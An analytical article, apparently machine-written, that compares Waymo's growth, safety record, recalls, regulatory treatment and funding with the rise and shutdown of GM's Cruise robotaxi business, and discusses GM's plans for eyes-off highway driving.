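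Highways are easier to drive on than city streets, but a car at 70 miles an hour travels more than 100 feet every second. A driver who has been reading or watching a film may need several seconds to understand what is happening before taking over. Claims Journal's *GM Targets 'Eyes-Off' Autonomous Driving for Pickups, SUVs* (2026) reports that some industry executives worry about this handover and about who is liable when it goes wrong. The few eyes-off systems carmakers have introduced, including one from Mercedes-Benz, mostly work at low speed and in small areas.

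The extension to pickups and large SUVs matters more to GM's profits than the Escalade IQ, an expensive electric model that sells in small numbers. Haq (2026), who leads GM's work on autonomy, explains in *Building the driver of the future* that GM wants a common design for petrol and electric vehicles that it can put into millions of cars. Customers buy these cars, charge or refuel them, clean them and sit in them, so GM avoids most of the costs that made robotaxis expensive.

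GM can also charge for the software. Carmakers earn about 10% on vehicles but can earn 30% to 40% on software services, according to the consultancy PwC. The bank UBS expects GM's digital revenue of all kinds to grow from $3.2 billion in 2026 to $9.6 billion in 2036. GM once hoped Cruise would bring in more than five times that amount, $50 billion, by 2030. The growth in digital revenue depends on drivers being willing to pay, which some executives doubt.

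Anderson has not ruled out a return to taxis. He said of private self-driving cars and robotaxis, "Ultimately, the two converge" (Popa, 2026, *GM says its self-driving cars will eventually double as robotaxis*). GM plans to start on highways and add other roads until its cars can drive everywhere a robotaxi fleet can.

But to work as a robotaxi, a private car that covered the same roads would also have to drive with no one ready to take over. GM would need remote staff, depots, permits to carry passengers and a way to find customers. Cruise had these or was arranging them when GM closed it.

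## Why did Waymo grow after Cruise stopped?

Waymo, owned by Google's parent, Alphabet, was only slightly ahead of Cruise when Cruise lost its California permits in October 2023. By November 2026, Waymo had 4,488 driverless cars, about eleven times as many as Cruise ever ran. The best-supported explanations are that Waymo's cars crashed less often and that Alphabet and outside investors kept paying for them. Waymo's earlier start and its choice of vehicles explain less.

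### Almost level in 2023

Waymo opened driverless rides to the public near Phoenix 16 months before Cruise did so in San Francisco. But Cruise began charging for driverless rides in San Francisco 14 months before Waymo could. Waymo (2023) announced its first million driverless miles in the same month that Cruise reached that mark.

| Measure | Cruise | Waymo |
|---|---|---|
| Work began | 2013 | 2009, as a Google project |
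| First driverless rides for the public | February 2022, San Francisco | October 2020, Phoenix |
| First driverless fares in San Francisco | June 2022 | August 2023 |
| Cars in San Francisco, August 2023 | 300 at night | About 250 |
| Cities with driverless cars, October 2023 | Six | Three |
| Driverless miles published by the end of 2023 | About 5 million | 7.1 million |

The gap opened afterwards. Waymo has driven about 98% of its driverless miles since Cruise stopped.

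| Date | Waymo's driverless miles | Fleet | Rides a week |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | Not stated | Not stated | 10,000 |
| June 2024 | 22.2 million | About 600 | About 50,000 |
| Spring 2025 | About 71 million | About 1,500 | 250,000 |
| December 2025 | 170.7 million | 3,067 | 288,000, the year's average |
| Autumn 2026 | More than 300 million | 4,488 | 357,000 in California alone |

The Verge reported Waymo's mileage and fleet size for 2024, and eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good* gives its weekly rides for May 2023 and April 2025. The two latest fleet counts come from recalls described in *Waymo under NHTSA recall query for school bus* (Wilson, 2026) and *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026). *Waymo supera 300 milhões de milhas autônomas, mas prejuízo dispara* (Fraga, 2026) reported in October that Waymo had passed 300 million miles.

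### Plans for 82,000 cars

Waymo's forecasts were no better than its rivals'. In 2012 Sergey Brin, Google's co-founder, said that ordinary people would be able to use self-driving cars within five years. In November 2017 John Krafcik, then Waymo's chief executive, expected the public to ride in driverless cars within a few months, but that took almost three years.

In 2018 Waymo announced plans to buy up to 62,000 Chrysler Pacifica minivans and up to 20,000 Jaguar I-Paces. Jaguar was to build the I-Paces in the first two years of production, and Waymo said they could provide a million trips a day. Both numbers were maximums, as in Uber's deal with Volvo, so Waymo broke no promise by buying fewer. Its whole fleet in November 2026 was about 5% of the combined maximum of 82,000.

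Waymo outlasted Cruise even though its plans were also unrealistic. It missed its dates and carried on, which was easier because its parent, Alphabet, had never told shareholders that robotaxis would supply a third of its revenue.

### Waymo's position in late 2026

Waymo was in 14 cities at the start of September, when it began admitting riders in Denver, San Diego and Tampa, according to Compton (2026) in *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*. By the end of October it was in 15, according to the Taiwanese news report *Waymo自動駕駛營收成長虧損擴大 Alphabet仍重金投資AI* (商傳媒, 2026). Lambert (2026), in *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*, reported that five service areas grew within a single week in October.

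Waymo's fleet is concentrated in a few of its cities. *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?* (Herger, 2026) reproduces Bloomberg's estimates of more than 1,200 cars in San Francisco, 900 in Los Angeles and 500 in Phoenix, but little more than 50 each in Orlando and Houston.

The best recent data on rides cover only California. Waymo completed 1.53 million driverless rides there in September 2026, or about 357,000 a week, up 50% in a year, according to *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026). California has nearly 60% of the cars in Bloomberg's estimates, so if cars elsewhere were equally busy, the national total would be about 600,000 rides a week. The 4 million a month in Herger's headline would be about 920,000 a week. Both figures are below the million a week that Waymo was aiming for by the end of 2026.

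Hubbard's data also show that Waymo drove a larger share of its Californian miles with no rider aboard, 47.9% in the third quarter compared with 41.1% in the second. The cars drove 18% more miles but gave 3% fewer rides. Waymo may have added cars faster than it gained customers, or sent cars to prepare new areas, but the data don't show which.

Waymo already served Phoenix's airport, and in October it added San Antonio's, according to Waymo's *From the road* (2026). But it halted its freeway service for more than two months in the middle of the year, and in November California barred its cars from freeways. During the summer pause, weekly rides in California fell by about 9%, which gives some idea of how much the ban may reduce ridership.

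Waymo has plenty of money but has not shown a profit. It raised $16 billion in February at a valuation of $126 billion and borrowed another $5 billion in October. Alphabet reports Waymo's results only as part of a division called Other Bets. The division's quarterly loss grew from $1.43 billion to $2.05 billion in a year, while its revenue rose 8%. Hong calculates that the division lost $5.50 for every dollar of revenue. If Waymo accounted for the whole loss, the $21 billion would last about two and a half years at the latest quarterly rate.

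### 271 million miles against human drivers

Waymo publishes its own comparison with human drivers, covering 271.3 million driverless miles to June 2026 in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Its researchers count crashes from federally required reports. They build the human benchmark from police records and state mileage data, leave out freeways, and give more weight to the neighbourhoods where Waymo drives most.

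| Type of crash | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85% to 99% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% | 77% to 85% |
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% | 79% to 85% |

The first two columns of numbers are calculated from Waymo's published differences and percentages. The ranges in the last column account for chance but not for uncertainty in the human rate. Waymo adjusts the human injury rate upward because about 32% of injury crashes are never reported to the police. Without that correction, Waymo's reduction would be about 74% instead of 82%, which is still far too large to be an artifact of the method.

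Waymo's cars avoided the most injury crashes at junctions, where they had 15 against an expected 404. They did worst in rear-end crashes, with 88 against an expected 169. These now make up nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes and include cases where another driver hit a Waymo from behind.

The strongest outside check comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read the description of every crash that self-driving companies reported from 2021 to 2024 and judged which ones an ordinary driver would have reported to the police. They found 64 such crashes involving Waymo's driverless cars in about 50 million miles. Smart Cities Dive reports rates of 1.28 per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers, which makes Waymo's rate 68% lower. Allowing for chance alone, the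 reduction could be anywhere from about 60% to 76%.

Waymo's safety advantage over human drivers varied by city. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports that Waymo's crash rate was 76% lower than human drivers' in Phoenix but only 35% lower in San Francisco. In Austin it was 4% higher, though Waymo had driven few miles there. Waymo's own study found 90% fewer injury crashes in San Francisco. The two studies don't contradict each other, because they count different kinds of crash over different years, but the 90% figure shouldn't be applied to all crashes.

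Insurance claims show a similar pattern. A study by the reinsurer Swiss Re with Waymo covered 25.3 million miles and found 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims, according to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026). All three comparisons use Waymo's count of its own miles, but only the IIHS researchers did not partner with Waymo.

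Nobody can yet say how Waymo's rate of fatal crashes compares with that of human drivers. Kalra and Paddock's requirement of 275 million miles applies only to a fleet with no deaths, and people have died in at least two crashes involving Waymo's cars, in San Francisco and Tempe in 2025. Waymo doesn't appear to have been at fault in either, but the method counts deaths regardless of fault. With two deaths, it requires about 580 million miles.

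### Objections to the figures

Streetsblog USA (2026) objected that the average human driver is far too low a standard, since that average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at a phone. Waymo answers that its comparison measures the effect on roads as they are, which is a fair response if the question is whether its cars reduce harm today. The Swiss Re study also partly addresses the demand for a higher standard, since it found that Waymo had 86% fewer property claims and 90% fewer injury claims than even drivers of the newest cars.

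Another objection is that Waymo's cars have no passengers to injure for nearly half their miles in California, which must account for some of the reduction in injuries. Waymo replies convincingly that airbag crashes fell by the same 82%, and airbags go off whether or not anyone is aboard.

The limits on where the cars drive are harder to dismiss. Quartz (2026) reported analysts' concern that Waymo's record comes only from urban roads it has mapped in advance. Waymo's published comparison with human drivers leaves out freeways, so it doesn't show whether the cars are safe there. Waymo also can't adjust for time of day, because the human mileage data are yearly averages.

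### School buses and closed lanes

Crash rates don't measure dangerous driving that hurts nobody. In Atlanta and Austin, Waymo's cars drove past stopped school buses with red lights flashing and stop arms out. Waymo changed its software in November 2025 and filed a recall covering 3,067 vehicles in December. NHTSA opened an inquiry into that recall on 6 November 2026. The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query* reports that most of the incidents came after the date when Waymo said it had finished installing the fix. Within a year, it was clear that the repair hadn't worked. Waymo reported no collisions, but children do run out from behind buses.

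Later that month California's DMV barred Waymo from freeways. Three cars had driven into closed construction zones near Burlingame, and a fourth had tried to get past a police car that was slowing traffic. The DMV called the cars an "imminent hazard to public safety", according to The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis*.

Days later Waymo filed two recalls, one for cars that entered closed freeway lanes and one for cars that failed to stay stopped when police directed traffic by hand. *Waymo Recall Covers 4,488 Robotaxis, and the Freeway Fix Isn't Ready Yet* (Hale, 2026) counts 11 entries into closed lanes. Waymo said nobody was hurt in those incidents and called the recalls a standard part of its approach to safety.

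Waymo has had other failures. Its earlier recalls followed low-speed collisions with a towed pickup truck, a utility pole, and gates and chains. In December 2025 a power cut in San Francisco knocked out traffic lights and left Waymos stranded across the city, much as ten Cruise cars had stalled in North Beach. In January 2026 a Waymo hit a child near a school in Santa Monica. The child had minor injuries, and Waymo said the car had braked from 17 miles an hour to under 6 before the impact.

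### The earlier start

Waymo started four years before Cruise, but the advantage was much harder to see in early 2023 than it is now. Both companies had driven a million miles without a driver by then. If the extra years decided the outcome, Waymo should already have been well ahead.

Waymo's head start may also have helped by giving it longer to find rare faults before it carried many passengers. It first tested without anyone in the driver's seat on public roads near Phoenix in 2017 and took about three years to open such rides to the public, while Cruise took 14 months. Neither company has published its fault reports from the time it opened, which would show whether Waymo used those years well.

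### Easier streets and slower growth

Waymo opened in Phoenix's suburbs, which have wide streets and little rain, and offered public driverless rides only there for two years. Cruise started in San Francisco and spread to five more cities in under a year. Cruise may have grown too fast, but this comparison alone does not prove it.

Waymo has also grown quickly. Its fleet grew about fivefold in the 18 months to December 2025, while Cruise's had nearly quadrupled in ten months. Waymo went from four cities to 15 in less than two years. But it had driven more than 20 million driverless miles when it began to grow at that speed, compared with about one million for Cruise.

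The crash that stopped Cruise happened in San Francisco, where Cruise had the most driving experience, so expansion to new cities did not directly cause it. Expansion could still have contributed if engineers trying to meet launch dates postponed work on how the car behaves after a collision. Cruise's internal task lists from the summer of 2023 would show whether they did.

### Better software or better luck?

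Both companies used cameras, radar and lidar, so the choice of sensors can't explain much. Software is a more likely explanation, and some of the evidence dates from before the crash. Chen and Shladover note that in its first million driverless miles, Waymo had 20 collisions and no reported injuries, while Cruise had 36 collisions and one injury. The comparison is unfair to Cruise because Waymo drove many of those miles in the suburbs.

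The figures for San Francisco alone avoid that problem. Waymo's driverless cars had about 14 crashes per million miles there, and Cruise's had about 60. Cruise's rate is probably too high, because the mileage used to calculate it seems to leave out much of Cruise's driving, but even the lowest plausible rate, about 15, is no better than Waymo's. In the first half of 2023, Cruise also had to retrieve stranded cars far more often than Waymo did. This evidence favours Waymo, but it rests on small numbers.

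Later data favour Waymo more clearly, though Cruise had stopped operating by then. In the third quarter of 2026, Waymo reported 6 contacts of any kind per million miles in California. Its remote staff helped a stopped car about once every 200 miles, whereas Cruise's cars opened a remote session every four or five miles. Cruise's figure includes requests that its cars then resolved on their own, so the true gap is smaller, but this probably doesn't account for all of the roughly forty-fold difference.

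The main alternative to this explanation is luck, which Waymo's figures can roughly test. Human drivers on the San Francisco streets where Waymo operates have 0.39 serious-injury crashes per million miles. Cars as safe as those drivers would have had about an 86% chance of at least one such crash over Cruise's five million driverless miles. At Waymo's rate of 0.02 per million miles, the chance would have been about 10%.

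Cruise's crash is therefore moderate evidence that its cars were less safe than Waymo's, but no evidence that they were less safe than human drivers. If Cruise's cars had been as safe as Waymo's, the chance of such a crash would have been one in ten. This calculation assumes that Cruise drove all its miles in San Francisco, and it relies on a single crash that another driver started.

### Cars bought from carmakers

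Like Cruise with the Origin, Google once designed a vehicle without a steering wheel. It showed the small two-seat pod in 2014, then retired the design in 2017 in favour of Chrysler's minivan. Waymo has since used ordinary vehicles with the controls left in, including the Ojai, a van built by the Chinese carmaker Zeekr. The Ojai opened to all riders in San Francisco, Phoenix and Los Angeles in August 2026 (Washenko, 2026, *Waymo Ojai vans are now available for all riders in three cities*).

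Waymo's choice of vehicle saved it from the delays and losses that GM suffered with the Origin. But that choice can't explain why Cruise stopped in 2023, because Cruise's driverless service ran on Bolts, and Cruise had as many cars as it could safely use. The choice of vehicle would have mattered later, when Cruise needed thousands more.

### Dealing with regulators

The California DMV suspended all of Cruise's driverless permits in 2023, but in 2026 it only barred Waymo from freeways and let it keep operating in cities. Nobody was hurt in Waymo's freeway incidents, and since April 2026 the DMV has had the power to restrict a company instead of suspending it. Both differences could help explain the lighter penalty, though Waymo's better relations with officials may also have protected it.

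Waymo has been more open about its crashes than Cruise was. It publishes its driverless mileage and a list that lets anyone match its figures to federal crash reports. IIHS could calculate a crash rate only for Waymo, because no other company supplied its mileage. Waymo says it contacted NHTSA on the day of the Santa Monica crash, while Cruise took a month to describe the dragging in a report.

Waymo's record has flaws. In 2022 it sued the DMV to keep some safety information secret. In late 2025 Austin's school district asked Waymo to keep its cars off the roads while buses were picking up and dropping off children, and Waymo refused. Its software fix then failed, so the district was right to ask.

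Waymo's candour probably explains why its setbacks have not led to shutdowns, but it doesn't explain why riders, cities and investors wanted more of the service. A fairer test of whether candour prevents shutdowns would be a severe injury that a Waymo caused and the company fully disclosed, which has not happened in California.

### Alphabet's money

Waymo kept growing because its parent company, Alphabet, kept funding it. Alphabet has paid for self-driving cars since 2009, and in July 2024 it committed another $5 billion to Waymo over several years, less than five months before GM stopped funding Cruise. That commitment looks wise now, though investors were also confident in Cruise in 2021, when they valued it at $30 billion. Both companies had ample money until the crash, so funding can't explain Cruise's faults in 2023.

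Alphabet's size only partly explains why it kept funding Waymo after GM chose to stop funding Cruise. In the third quarter of 2026, the loss from Other Bets, the Alphabet segment that includes Waymo, was about 5% of Alphabet's operating profit. GM's spending on Cruise in 2024 was a similar share of the cash its car business generated. These are different measures, but the financial burden was comparable.

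Outside investors' decisions help distinguish the effect of Waymo's funding from that of its performance. In October 2024 Waymo raised $5.6 billion from Alphabet and others. GM was also looking for investors in Cruise that year but announced none. Investors were evidently willing to fund robotaxis, but not Cruise's on the terms GM could offer. Alphabet's support was therefore partly a result of Waymo's performance as well as a cause of its growth.

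### Could Cruise have grown as large?

Cruise could have matched Waymo's fleet only if someone had funded the expansion. Waymo has raised or borrowed $26.6 billion since October 2024, more than twice what GM spent on Cruise in nearly nine years. Waymo hasn't spent all of that money, and Cruise might have needed less. But GM wanted a 20% return on new capital, and two years after GM left the robotaxi business, Waymo has not shown a profit.

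Cruise's cars would also have had to become much safer than human drivers. Waymo drove 33.3 million miles in California in the third quarter of 2026. If Cruise had driven that far in San Francisco with an average person's safety record, it would have had about 13 crashes with serious injuries, or one a week, compared with fewer than one in the whole quarter at Waymo's rate. California regulators would not have tolerated that many. Cruise lost its permits after a single such crash, partly because of its own conduct.

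Cruise could have offered a smaller service in Texas or Arizona, since it had run driverless cars in both states and had arranged to carry Uber passengers in 2025. A fleet of several thousand cars by 2026 was possible but unlikely.
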